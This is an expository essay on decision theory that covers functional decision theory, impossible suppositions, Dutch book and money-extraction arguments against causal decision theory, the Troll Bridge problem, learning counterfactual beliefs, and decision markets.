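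The agent can be certain that A returns X and still suppose that it does Y, because the supposition replaces A. The spurious proof depends on the agent's actual code, so it fails once the supposition replaces that code. Taylor therefore thinks Nesov's rule is unnecessary here.

Supposing that the robot's code had been B causes problems because it changes the past. The programmers would have written something different, and other things might have been different too. One critic imagined an agent that has faced many choices between left and right and has always found $10 on the left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs might exist mainly in strange worlds where the right-hand path pays $100, so the agent might go right expecting $100 that isn't there.

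Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger, because someone who sees an agent go right should more readily conclude that it isn't trying to maximize money than that going right maximizes money. This is a good reason to imagine a world where the agent has different code rather than one where the same code produces an impossible output. But it doesn't answer the critic's objection that an agent shouldn't base its choice on either kind of world. Taylor accepted that her proposal wasn't yet a complete theory.

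### Functional decision theory

*Functional decision theory* does suppose the impossible output, at least as its authors present it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set it out in a 2018 paper. They treat an agent's method of choosing as a mathematical function, which takes a decision problem and returns an option. To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that this function returns it. If δ is the function, the value of an option is

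U(A) = Σ P(O‖δ returns A) × u(O, A)

Causal decision theory uses P(O‖A) in the same place. The change matters when something else in the world depends on the same function, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A causal agent defects against its copy because it treats the copy's action as fixed. An agent that instead supposes a different output from their shared function also supposes that both programs' actions change. It therefore compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

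In Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory recommends taking one box because the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. Evidential decision theory also recommends one box, but the two theories can disagree in other cases. Suppose an agent enjoys smoking, which is harmless, but a lesion present from birth causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential agent may avoid smoking because it is evidence of the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the output of its decision function doesn't affect whether it has the lesion.

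Some of functional decision theory's recommendations are harder to accept. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, it is still supposed to leave the other $1,000 behind. Schwarz gives a similar example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer who predicts people very well demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Under the theory, the victim should not pay, because people who don't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed, but he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

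The supposition can also change more than the agent might want. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having a child would make him miserable, and thinks his father faced the same choice and used the same theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So according to the theory he should have a child, though nothing he does now can affect whether he was born.

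Putting the theory into a program also raises a practical problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider a diagram like Pearl's, with an extra node for the output of the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. To draw the arrows, the program would have to recognize its own algorithm elsewhere, even if it were written in another programming language. It would also have to determine how a change in its output affects programs that only resemble it, such as one that copies its choice 80% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for doing this.

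An agent can avoid this simply in the basic five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen notes that if the payoff depends only on the action, the agent can ask what the universe would return for some other program that takes the $10. Such a program is possible, so the answer is 10, and the agent doesn't need to be uncertain about its own action. But an agent that only evaluates other programs in its place can't use logic to recognize copies of itself, which is why he studied the harder kind of conditional.

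### Beliefs under an impossible supposition

Functional decision theory doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its choice, but it needs a value for P(O‖δ returns A) when δ in fact returns something else. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate this value, a problem they themselves consider the main open question for their theory.

He raises three worries. First, when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. An agent that did the same when supposing that its function returns "two boxes" would conclude that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million. Second, the agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function doesn't return "two boxes". If the agent is also certain of the supposition,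 it violates the laws of probability. Third, when an agent supposes that its function gives a different answer in one decision problem, it isn't clear how much else changes, including whether the function's answers to other problems stay the same.

The second worry applies to any design that requires beliefs under a supposition to form a probability distribution. Schwarz suggests avoiding it by supposing something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent that takes one box here". Such agents are possible, even if they don't follow functional decision theory.

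Kocurek (2024) develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my decision function" can refer to the function an agent actually has, or to whichever function it has in the situation it is considering. "The number of planets is odd" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can be about the number eight, which couldn't be odd, or about how many planets there are, which could have been different. On the second reading, "my decision function returns one box" describes a possible situation in which the agent has a different function. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to give the recommendations that the theory's supporters want in Newcomb's problem, the lesion case and Death in Damascus.

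The supposition becomes impossible only if the agent is certain that it would have the same function whatever that function returned. Hardly anyone is in this position, since people don't know exactly how they make decisions, but a program that can read its own code might be. If Taylor is right, though, even such a program needn't hold its code fixed, so perfect self-knowledge doesn't force it to suppose something impossible.

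For agents that hold their function fixed, Kocurek lists several accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds and rank all worlds, possible and impossible, by similarity to the actual one. Others extend causal diagrams to include mathematical facts. The account Kocurek helped develop treats an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. For example, someone who supposes that a contradiction is true is considering a way of using "and" and "not" that allows "P and not P" to be true.

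This answers Schwarz's second worry. The laws of probability use "not" and "and" in their classical senses. An agent can give probability 1 to a sentence it writes as "P and not P" if its "and" and "not" have other meanings under the supposition. The probability of "P and not P" is still zero in the classical senses. The agent's beliefs can therefore form a proper distribution, even though some of the sentences it accepts look contradictory.

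The reply shows that such beliefs are possible, but not which ones the agent should have. In the five-and-ten problem, there is presumably one interpretation of the agent's code on which its function returns 10 and the universe returns 10, and another on which its function returns 10 and the universe returns 0. Both give a consistent distribution, but only the first leads the agent to take the $10. Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable and accepts that this leaves part of the problem unsolved. Kocurek suggests, among other things, that artificial agents might learn by trial which rankings of worlds, or which diagrams, give them the most utility in typical situations.

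## Must beliefs under a supposition match conditional probabilities?

Kocurek leaves open which beliefs an agent should have under an impossible supposition. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski (2021) suspects that looking for one correct set of beliefs is a mistake. He compares counterfactuals to probability theory, whose axioms require that P(not-X) = 1 − P(X) but don't determine how likely rain is. He wants a theory of counterfactuals that likewise sets a few rules of coherence and leaves everything else open. He credits this view to the researcher Sam Eisenstat.

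An agent built this way stores a *counterfactual expectation* for each option, which is the utility it expects supposing it takes that option. It doesn't calculate this number from its conditional probabilities. If it also has credences about its own actions, it has a *conditional expectation* for each option, Jeffrey's V(A). The two numbers can differ, and Demski's main question is whether a rational agent would let them differ.

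### A very permissive rule

Demski first describes a theory he rejects, *permissive counterfactual decision theory*. Let C(O|A) be the statement that O holds counterfactually given A. Here "counterfactual" means a conditional statement, and the theory has one basic axiom about it:

If A is true and C(O|A) is true, then O is true.

Stalnaker's and Lewis's conditionals obey this axiom as well, because the closest world to one where A is true is that world itself. The axiom lets an agent test a counterfactual by taking the option it describes. If the agent believes it would be on time if it took the bus, then takes the bus and is late, the belief was false. But the axiom doesn't restrict beliefs about options the agent doesn't take, so an agent on the bus may believe that walking would have made it a millionaire.

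The theory may include further axioms, as long as they are weak enough to allow two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Demski would like the beliefs under each supposition to form a sensible probability distribution, but he hesitates to require them to obey too much logic, because an agent that has proved it won't take an option could then have no consistent beliefs about taking it. Schwarz has a similar worry about functional decision theory.

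The permissive theory also has no version of Nesov's rule and no forced exploration. Without forced exploration, the agent tries an option that looks worse only when it expects to learn enough from the result to justify trying it. Forced exploration would eventually make the agent press a button that destroyed the world, if it had one.

Demski uses a small version of Newcomb's problem to show how much this permits. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expected one-boxing. Let q be the agent's credence that it will take one box.

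| | One box | Two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional expectation | 10 | 1 |
| Causal counterfactual expectation | 10q | 1 + 10q |

An agent that uses the second row takes both boxes. If it is certain of this beforehand, q is zero, so it expects $1 and gets $1. It also expects that taking one box would have brought it nothing, but this doesn't violate the axiom because the agent didn't take one box. An agent that uses the first row takes one box and also satisfies the axiom.

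### A Dutch book against any gap

Demski rejects the permissive theory because of a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. If someone's credence is 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't, she would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. She pays $1.10 in total and gets $1 back whether or not it rains. In the standard case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's own betting rates, yet the bets together produce a sure loss. Philosophers use such cases to argue that credences should obey the axioms of probability.

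Demski first made the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and tightened it the following year. It applies to any option whose conditional and counterfactual expectations differ. In the simplified bus example, the agent tends to take the bus on clear days, and its credence that it will take the bus is 0.5. A punctual ride is worth 8 and a late one −2. The agent's conditional expectation for the bus is 6, while its counterfactual expectation, calculated by imaging, is 4.

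A bookmaker sells the agent a bet that applies only if it takes the bus. The bet pays the utility of the ride minus 4, so the agent receives 4 if the bus is on time and pays 6 if it is late. If the agent walks, the bet pays nothing. The bookmaker makes two offers:

| When | Offer | What the bet is worth to the agent | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deciding | Buy the bet for 0.6 | (0.4 × 4) − (0.1 × 6) = 1 | Buys |
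| While deciding, supposing the bus | Sell it back for 0.3 | (0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 6) = 0 | Sells |
| While deciding, supposing it walks | Sell it back for 0.3 | 0, because the bet is void | Sells |

The agent pays 0.6, gets 0.3 back, and no longer has the bet. It has lost 0.3 whichever way it travels.

The first line uses the agent's ordinary credences, 0.4 for taking the bus and arriving on time and 0.1 for taking it and arriving late. Before it decides, the agent treats its own journey like any other uncertain event. While deciding, it evaluates everything, including the bet, under the supposition of an option. The counterfactual probability of arriving on time is lower, which makes the bet worthless. If the counterfactual expectation were the higher of the two, the bookmaker would reverse the bet.

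The bookmaker couldn't be sure of a profit from an agent that used conditional probabilities throughout. Supposing that it takes the bus, the agent would value the bet at (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 6) = 2 and keep it. It would sell the bet only if it walked.

### What the argument assumes

The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't know. It uses the agent's expectations to design the bet and the agent's credence in taking the bus to set the price. It profits whichever choice the agent makes, so it doesn't need to predict the choice.

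The agent receives no new evidence between the two offers, so it can't be defended on the grounds that people often sell a bet when their situation changes. Even if it did receive new evidence, it should not buy a bet that it knows it will want to sell at a lower price whatever it learns. This criticism seems right, although a causal theorist can reply that the two valuations have different purposes. The first is a forecast of how well the agent's bus rides go, and the second is an estimate of what taking the bus would cause.

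The argument also assumes that the bets don't disturb the decision. The chance to win 4 if the bus is punctual might tempt the agent to take the bus. Demski therefore makes the bets tiny. At a thousandth of the size, the agent loses only 0.0003, but it is still certain to lose. He also assumes that the agent doesn't believe that accepting a bet would cause something unrelated and terrible, since an agent with that belief could reasonably refuse every bet. Ordinary Dutch books rely on the same assumption.

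Most importantly, the agent must have a positive credence in taking the bus. The bet was worth 1 at the start only because the agent multiplied a gap of 2 by a credence of 0.5. At a credence of 0.01, the bet would be worth 0.02, and the bookmaker could take less than 0.02 from the agent. At a credence of zero, the agent would pay nothing for the bet.

A causal theorist might therefore reply that an agent can work out what it will do. It would then assign credence one to that option and zero to every other, so the argument would apply only to the option it takes, where the two expectations already agree. Demski answers that real agents seldom know their choices with certainty, and that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents that sometimes act unpredictably.

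This reply has a weakness when all the unpredictability comes from forced random exploration. Suppose the agent chooses to walk but random exploration occasionally puts it on the bus. It sells the bet as part of its plan to walk, when the bet is void anyway. If exploration puts it on the bus instead, it may still have the bet, which could pay off, so the loss is no longer certain. Demski accepts that such an agent isn't itself Dutch-booked, but still treats the recommendation to sell as a point against causal decision theory.

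The argument as it stands doesn't apply to an agent with no credences about its options, because such an agent can't price the first bet, but a variant might. Suppose the agent takes conditional probability as basic, as Hájek does, and has P(on time|bus) = 0.8 alongside P(on time‖bus) = 0.6. The bookmaker can offer the same bet for a price of 1, which the agent pays only if it takes the bus. The conditional expectation of this deal is 2 − 1 = 1, whatever the agent's credence in taking the bus, so the agent accepts.

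While deciding, when the agent supposes that it takes the bus, it expects the deal to cost it 1. It will therefore agree to pay 0.5 to cancel the deal, and this agreement also applies only if it takes the bus. It then loses 0.5 if it takes the bus and nothing if it walks. The agent can lose and can't gain, though this isn't a full Dutch book. Demski describes a similar, weaker argument for options with zero credence. An agent can avoid both problems if its only beliefs about the bus are the ones it forms by supposing that it takes the bus.

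Even a flawless Dutch book might not show that an agent is irrational, especially when the bets come at different times. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani, 2015) proposes that a Dutch book shows incoherence only if the bets would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for the axioms of probability passes this test, but a well-known argument for Reflection, the principle that people should defer to their own future credences, fails it. Demski himself was unsure in *Dutch-Booking CDT* how much weight such arguments should have.

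### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, reach a similar conclusion using a seller who predicts what a buyer will do. The seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. The buyer knows that her predictions are right with probability 0.75.

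Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the money with probability 0.25. His expected loss is $1 − (0.25 × $3) = $0.25, so an evidential agent buys nothing.

A causal agent treats the contents as fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be its credences that the seller predicted it would take the first or the second box, and p₀ its credence that she predicted neither. Then

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

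Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these add up to 1 + p₀. At least one box therefore has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing the money, and the agent expects to gain at least (0.5 × 3) − 1 = $0.50 by buying it. The agent buys a box, and then agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

This loss is only expected. To make it certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to avoid the offer. A causal agent knows that it would buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

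The problem comes from the causal calculation on Tuesday, since an agent that used evidential decision theory on Monday but knew it would use the causal theory on Tuesday would also pay. As in Demski's argument, the agent evaluates a choice one way in advance and another way while making it. His argument covers any gap between the two expectations, including the one in the bus example, but it relies on bets about the agent's own action. Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument relies on a predictor instead, and their agent needs credences about her prediction on Tuesday. On Monday the agent only has to forecast a later choice, which even most defenders of the strong thesis about deliberation allow.

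### How causal theorists can reply

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which makes it harder for causal theorists to deny that anyone could predict them well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. A causal buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05 by buying one of the boxes, but he actually loses an average of 1 − (0.45 × 2.10), or about $0.055. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

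If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, he gets the money half the time and makes a profit on average. The seller can respond by watching for a coin and emptying both boxes when she sees one. Randomizing then causes a loss, so a causal agent won't do it. Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't help, because none of the three options passes it. If the buyer had decided to buy one box, the other would look better, and if he had decided to buy neither, both would look full.

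A causal theorist can instead accept the recommendation and argue that agents often have good reasons to judge a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before the prediction but would take both boxes afterwards, because it can influence the prediction only beforehand. In the two-box offer, the seller made her prediction on Sunday and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday, so the change of view is much harder to defend.

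It also conflicts with a principle that many causal theorists seem to rely on. Two-boxers reason that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that an identifiable alternative would leave you better off. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses Arif Ahmed's argument that whatever supports this principle also supports the same principle for sequences of choices. The agent that pays $0.20 on Monday knows that refusing both offers would have left it $0.20 better off.

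A different reply appeals to risk. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) considers a closely related case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which causal decision theory seems to recommend a risky option over a safe one. Solomon shows that the theory recommends the risky option only to risk-neutral agents. Causal theorists can therefore either adopt a risk-averse version of their theory or argue that risk aversion is irrational and that the intuition favouring the safe option is mistaken.

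Risk aversion would probably protect an agent from the original offer, which the agent sees as an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. Risk aversion is less useful against a better predictor. If the seller is right 99% of the time, she can put $50 in the boxes and still expect a profit of $0.50. The causal buyer sees at least an even chance of gaining $49 and risks losing only $1, an offer that only an extremely cautious agent would refuse.

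Two further replies also change the theory. On Monday, the buyer could choose a plan for both days and then follow it. He would plan to buy nothing, since that is clearly better than paying to opt out. But this makes no difference if he faces only Tuesday's offer. Alternatively, he could consider several credence functions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by its worst case. He would then buy nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Of the replies that keep two-boxing, this one seems to me the most promising, but it requires giving up the idea that each option has a single distribution over outcomes.

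*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) suggests that causal decision theory is open to such arguments because it lets an agent's choice depend on outcomes the agent knows are impossible. In Demski's small Newcomb problem, for example, nobody can get $11 from a perfect predictor, but the causal calculation still gives that outcome a weight of q when the agent supposes that it takes both boxes. A causal theorist would say that the agent should consider what taking both boxes would cause, even if it knows that the $11 outcome never occurs.

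### Troll Bridge

If these arguments are sound, a designer could replace every counterfactual expectation with the corresponding conditional expectation and use evidential decision theory. *Troll Bridge* describes a case in which this goes badly. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays where it is. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.

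*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains the mathematical result behind the story, which Eisenstat found. The agent in that paper acted only on proofs, so it understandably refused to rely on the consistency of arithmetic. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to take a small risk. If it assigned a 1% chance to the troll destroying the bridge, crossing would have an expected value of (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 10) = 9.8.

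The agent in the probabilistic version is certain of anything it can prove. It follows these rules:

- If its credence that it will cross is zero, it crosses.
- If its credence that it will stay is zero, it stays.
- Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher conditional expectation, and it stays if there is a tie.

The first two rules are versions of Nesov's rule and prevent the agent from dividing by zero. The troll considers the first rule a bad reason to cross, and destroys the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

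Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", read as a material conditional. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T is provable.
2. The agent is then certain of T. If its credence in crossing is above zero, its conditional expectation for crossing is −10, which is worse than 0 for staying.
3. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It can't be crossing because that looked better, so it must be following the first rule.
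4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if T is provable, T is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, T is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would bring it −10, so it stays. It would stay whatever its credence that its own logic is sound, and however small the possible loss, even a millionth of a unit.

The argument resembles the one about the smoker and the lesion in that the agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign that its reasoning had failed. But the agent could have crossed safely for a good reason, and it has no independent evidence that its reasoning is faulty.

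One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was sensible not to cross. If it acts only on proofs, then crossing would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply was that an agent should work out an action's consequences before treating the action as a sign of madness. A chess player who assumed only a lunatic would make a certain move might expect to play terribly afterwards, and so never find out that the move was good. The reader's defence works better for the agent that acts only on proofs than for the probabilistic one, which can cross without proving anything about its consistency.

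### Changing the rules of the bridge

The proof depends on the rule that makes the agent cross when its credence in crossing is zero. But dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help, because the troll can treat a tie as another bad reason for crossing.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem either, since it also makes the agent cross for a reason other than crossing being a good idea. If the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, the proof works much as before. The result is particularly strange for an agent that uses *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Such an agent might cross safely many times, gaining 10 on each crossing, then find the proof and never cross again.

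An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason logically can avoid this. If it initially expects the bridge to be safe, it crosses, gets 10, and keeps crossing. A logical agent could imitate this if it were made less strict about accepting what it proves. Demski considers that worth exploring but unprincipled, because accepting proofs is otherwise an advantage and the exception would exist only to avoid one bad result.

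### Agreement in fact but not in every hypothesis

If the agent has a separate counterfactual expectation, it can accept every proof it finds and still cross. Suppose its third rule now uses counterfactual expectations, which are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying.

The second step of the proof still shows that the conditional expectation of crossing would be −10 if T were provable. But the third step fails, because crossing need not have looked worse to the agent. The counterfactual expectation of crossing could still be 10, since no axiom requires it to change whenever the agent proves a material conditional. So the agent might be crossing for a good reason, in which case the troll would leave the bridge alone. The fifth line therefore doesn't follow, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

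Without the proof of T, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. Its two expectations then agree, so Demski's bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The expectations differ only under the hypothesis that T is provable, which the agent considers during the argument and then abandons.

On this basis, Demski proposes a compromise in which an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in actual situations but needn't agree within every hypothetical situation the agent considers. The two expectations must come from different sources and still agree. If the agent calculated the counterfactual expectation from the conditional one, it would know that it had done so, and the third step would apply again.

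A troll could try to defeat the compromise by counting any difference between the two expectations as a bad reason to cross. Demski replies that this troll would punish anyone who decides differently from an evidential agent. Since an evidential agent never crosses, nobody could cross safely, and refusing would no longer be a mistake. The reply is fair, but much depends on what counts as a "bad reason". The troll is allowed to adapt to an agent that breaks ties in favour of crossing, but not to one that crosses because its counterfactual expectation is high.

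Demski calls the theory he wants *restrictive counterfactual decision theory*. It would add axioms to the permissive theory so that, where an agent gets good feedback, its counterfactual expectations approach its conditional ones. The axioms must be strong enough to make the two match in cases like Newcomb's problem. But they must not imply that C(O|A) is true whenever the agent can prove the material conditional A → O, because a proof that crossing is bad would then stop the agent from crossing.

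Demski also considers a new kind of conditional probability that doesn't follow such proofs. This would depart further from the ratio formula than Hájek does, since he accepts the formula whenever its terms exist and P(A) is above zero. Suppose an agent is certain of T and gives crossing a credence of 0.5. Its credence that it crosses and gets 10 is then zero, so the formula makes the probability of getting 10 given crossing zero. Demski would have to allow a higher probability, even though the formula doesn't divide by zero here.

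Demski said in 2021 that he hadn't constructed a theory of either kind. He thought the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled, provided the mathematics worked out, and listed questions for others to work on. Readers later asked him whether anyone had made progress, but as of July 2026 no one had answered in the comments below his essay. One reader had sketched a theory that was supposed to avoid the Dutch book and cross the bridge, but hadn't fully formalized it or explained how an agent would learn its counterfactual expectations.

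## How can beliefs about actions not taken be tested?

An agent that stores counterfactual expectations has to learn them from experience, but it experiences only the results of the options it takes. If it takes the bus and arrives on time, it has checked its belief about the bus but not its belief that it would have been late on foot, and it can't repeat the same morning to find out.

This is the same problem as in the treatment example, which the statistician Paul Holland named the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. The problem is worse for a deliberating agent, because the beliefs it would like to test also determine which outcomes it will see. If it underrates walking, it doesn't walk, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

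### Indirect evidence

Some beliefs about actions not taken are much better than others. *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) asks what would have happened if someone had put her hand in a fire, if the US government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, and if there had been no gravity. The answer is obvious for the fire and debatable for Lehman Brothers, but nobody has any idea what would have happened without gravity.

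In this model, a reasoner gives weights to many hypotheses and discards those that actual events have refuted. To judge an action nobody took, she takes each possible outcome and adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. The hypothesis that objects put in fire burn has survived many tests, while guesses about a world without gravity have survived only because they were never tested.

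New evidence can also change a belief about an action not taken, even long after the choice. For example, a traveller who walked to work may think the bus would have been quicker, then hear in the evening that it broke down. But Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a reasoner who sees everything that follows from her hypotheses can't improve her predictions by treating her counterfactual beliefs as extra observations, because she derived them from those same hypotheses.

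A more direct test is to take the action in similar cases and see what happens. *What Should I Believe About What Would Have Been the Case?* (Huber, 2014) discusses James Woodward's version of this test. If 1,000 people take a painkiller and 800 feel better, this supports a claim about people of that kind, but it doesn't by itself show whether Simone de Beauvoir would have felt better on a particular morning in 1950. Inferring a single case from frequencies usually requires assuming that the cases are independent and have the same chances, and Huber calls these strong assumptions. An agent that takes the bus on some mornings to learn about the others makes the same assumptions.

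### Called-off bets and stored counterfactuals

An agent's beliefs about its options can be set up as two kinds of bet, which differ in what happens when the agent doesn't take the option. In a *called-off bet* on arriving on time given that the agent takes the bus, the bookmaker refunds the stake if the agent walks. A bet on the stored counterfactual "if the agent took the bus, it would be on time" stays open even if the agent walks, and its value then depends on what the agent believes about the bus ride that didn't happen.

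One can build a called-off bet from two ordinary bets. In the simplified bus example, the agent assigns probability 0.4 to taking the bus and arriving on time, 0.1 to taking it and arriving late, and 0.5 to walking. Suppose the agent buys one ticket that pays $10 if it takes the bus and arrives on time, and another that pays $8 if it walks. Each ticket is worth $4 by the agent's own credences, so the agent pays $8 in total.

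| What happens | $10 ticket pays | $8 ticket pays | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus, on time | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Bus, late | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Walks | $0 | $8 | $8 |

If the agent walks, it gets its $8 back, exactly as if the bookmaker had called off the bet. In general, the fair price s for a called-off bet that pays $10 must satisfy

s = 10 × P(A and O) + s × P(not A)

Moving the last term to the left gives s × P(A) = 10 × P(A and O), so s is 10 × P(O|A) whenever P(A) is above zero. An agent needs a credence in walking to price the two tickets separately. Without that credence, it could still buy the called-off bet as a single contract if it treats P(O|A) as basic instead of deriving it from P(A and O) and P(A).

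A bet on the stored counterfactual has a different price. Under imaging, the agent's credence that it would be on time if it took the bus is 0.6, so a ticket that pays $10 if this is true costs $6. Suppose the agent then walks. It tends to walk when the roads are busy, so it had given 0.5 credence to walking but only 0.2 to walking while the roads were clear. Its credence in the counterfactual therefore drops to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the ticket is now worth $4. The buyer has lost $2 on paper, although no bus ride has shown whether the counterfactual was true. A report that the roads were clear would raise the price to $10, but only because the agent already believes that the bus is on time when the roads are clear.

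### Newcomb's problem over many rounds

Refunds matter most when two hypotheses agree about every outcome the agent sees. Demski's example in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* repeats the small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one if a perfect predictor expected one-boxing. On what he calls the physical causality hypothesis, the contents of the opaque box don't depend on the choice. On the logical causality hypothesis, they do. The payoffs that an agent should expect then depend on its credence in one-boxing as follows:

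| Credence in one-boxing | Physical: one box | Physical: two boxes | Logical: one box | Logical: two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the agent is sure which action it will take, the hypotheses disagree only about the other action, so the agent learns nothing from the round. When it considers both actions equally likely, the hypotheses disagree about both. The logical figure then turns out to be correct whichever action the agent takes, so the agent seems to have a chance to learn.

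Demski imagines the agent's beliefs as prices in a market, where traders who bet well gain influence. Suppose traders who believe the physical hypothesis hold most of the money and the agent is undecided. A claim to the payoff from one-boxing costs 5 and a claim to the payoff from two-boxing costs 6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the one-box claim and sells the two-box claim.

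If the agent takes one box and gets 10, the trader gains 5 on the one-box claim. With stored counterfactuals, the two-box claim stays open. The opaque box held 10, so on the physical hypothesis two-boxing would have paid 11. The price of the two-box claim rises from 6 to 11, and the trader loses the 5 he gained. He still thinks two-boxing would have paid 1, but no later observation can show whether he is right. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the trader gains 5 on the two-box claim and loses 5 on the one-box claim.

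| Agent takes | Trader's result with stored counterfactuals | Trader's result with called-off bets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 |
| Two boxes | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 |

At the same prices, called-off bets return the trader's stake on the action the agent didn't take, and he keeps the 5. He makes money every round, so the logical hypothesis gains influence until it sets the prices. With stored counterfactuals, he only breaks even, and he would do worse if he bet more on the untaken option. Demski suspects that the physical hypothesis can then dominate forever, but he leaves the question open.

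### Is the physical hypothesis irrational?

There is a good case for the physical hypothesis. After the agent takes one box, the $1 it left behind is still in plain view. The boxes held $11 in total, so a causal theorist will say that two-boxing would have paid $11. No experiment refutes this claim, because the contents of the boxes change with the action in every round.

Sam Eisenstat once offered Demski another defence. An agent that mainly believes the physical hypothesis takes one box only to explore, since taking both always looks better by $1. It might therefore suspect that the predictor puts in the $10 to reward exploration and would leave the box empty if the agent took one box for any other reason. All its experience fits this suspicion, and further exploration could not correct it.

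Demski agrees that learning is impossible in such a world, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis everywhere. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent should be able to take the $10 bill a few times and learn that it is worth more. If the agent could always explain away its successes as rewards for exploring, it would never learn this.

Called-off bets also have a weakness, because they only measure how an option turns out when someone takes it. In the treatment example, 66% of treated patients recovered, although 75% would have recovered if the doctors had treated everyone. The rates differ because the doctors treated mostly severe cases, and refunding bets on untreated patients doesn't correct for that. A trader who made called-off bets on the doctors' records would therefore profit by using the 66% figure and lose money by using 75%, even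 though the 75% figure reflects more knowledge of what the treatment does.

So the trader's winnings are evidence that the logical hypothesis better predicts what the agent gets when it takes an option, but they can't establish what the agent would have received on a given day by choosing differently. A causal theorist can accept every payout and keep his view, though over 100 rounds he earns $100 by taking both boxes, while one-boxers earn $1,000.

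Demski would like the agent to learn the logical hypothesis, so he considers replacing stored counterfactuals with called-off bets. The two-ticket construction isn't suitable, because its price follows the ratio formula, and an agent that relies on that formula refuses to cross the troll's bridge. He therefore wants the called-off bet to be a basic contract with its own price. He expects such an agent would still need Nesov's rule, because the agent learns nothing from a bet that the bookmaker always calls off.

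### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using called-off bets to make real decisions. In a *decision market*, traders forecast the result of each available action, and someone uses the forecasts to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes this as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action, and a decision rule that turns their forecasts into a choice. The organizer voids the markets for the actions not taken.

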